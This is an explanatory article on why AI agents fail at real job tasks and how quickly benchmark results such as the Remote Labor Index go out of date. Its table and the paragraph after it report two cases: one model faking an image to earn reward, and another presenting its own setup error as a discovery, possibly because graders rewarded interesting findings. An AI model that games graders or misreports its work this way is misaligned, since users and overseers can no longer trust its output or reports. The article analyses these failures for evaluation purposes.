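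OpenAI also determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first of its publicly released models to do so. In an October post subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Epoch AI was more sceptical about whether the previous generation could automate AI research.

### Why agents fail

More environments would fix some of these failures much more easily than others. An agent may never have practised the skill it needs, or graders may have rewarded poor work in training because they couldn't recognise good work. The agent may also lack information that an employee would have, or fail to learn from its earlier mistakes. The table gives the most likely cause of several failures.

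| Failure | Likely cause | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a discovery | Unpractised skill | Supply or transfer |
| Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph | Quality that is hard to grade | Grading |
| GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom | Reward for work that looks good | Grading |
| Models did worse when the client's wishes were unclear | Missing context | Transfer |
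| Models did not improve at a board game with practice in July | No learning over time | Transfer |

GPT-6 Astra may never have practised checking its own experiments, or it may have learned that graders reward an interesting finding more than an admission of error. These causes are easy to confuse, but more environments of the same kind would help with the first and make the second worse.

Researchers could often find the cause of a failure by changing one thing and repeating the task. If the agent succeeds once it has the missing information, the problem was a lack of context. Fable 5.1 already had many examples of Epoch AI's style, so a lack of context probably doesn't explain its cluttered graph. If an agent is corrected and makes the same mistake the following week, it isn't learning on the job. To test whether a failure comes from a lack of practice, a company could train the model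 on a few hundred similar tasks with reliable graders and see whether it improves on new ones.

Evaluators can also score different qualities separately. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), human reviewers checked agents' code changes for missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, incorrect formatting and other faults. Ordinary test suites mainly detect missing functionality. An agent that fails only on documentation probably needs a better grader, while one that leaves out a main feature may lack the skill to build it.

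According to a commenter on Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6% of failed projects in the original Remote Labor Index study were below professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Software can detect many of the incomplete projects, for example by checking for a missing file or a video that stops after eight seconds. Writing a grader that recognises a professional design is much harder.

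None of this shows how common each cause would be in a real job. An agent that gets one attempt at each of 11 unrelated tasks can't repeat a mistake from last month or forget why it made a decision months earlier. Failures to learn over time would therefore be rare in these tests even if they were the most common reason for dismissing an agent.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that these failures may not last. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho describes trying to automate his own job in February 2026. The agents failed every task. By October, agents met 65% of the rubric in Epoch AI's larger test and could make its basic charts. The two tests used different tasks, so this isn't a direct measure of progress, but few employers deciding today whether to use an agent would rely on the February results.

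The Remote Labor Index allows a better comparison, because the projects have stayed the same. The highest automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A rate that grew sixfold every eight months would soon pass 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*). These rose from about 0.026 to 0.19, a factor of 7.3. If they kept rising by that factor every eight months, the automation rate would reach about 58% in early 2027 and 91% by late 2027.

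This trend line is based on two data points, and better models account for only part of the rise. The newer agents also had better software, larger budgets and a critic to review their work. Employers can use these improvements too, but adding a critic is a one-time gain. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones agents can already do.

Other tests are also becoming outdated quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported a success rate of about one in four on what appears to be an earlier version of Agents' Last Exam, compared with 45.9% on the current one. The tasks have changed since then, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher on the exam than GPT-6 Astra, for less than a third of the cost.

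But some failures disappear faster than others. Agents mastered Epoch AI's basic charts before they could design a clear graphic or interpret an experiment, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have gotten better at hard problems but worse at understanding requests. If that pattern continues, companies will hand over more tasks to agents every few months, and the remaining work will increasingly be deciding what to ask for and judging the results.
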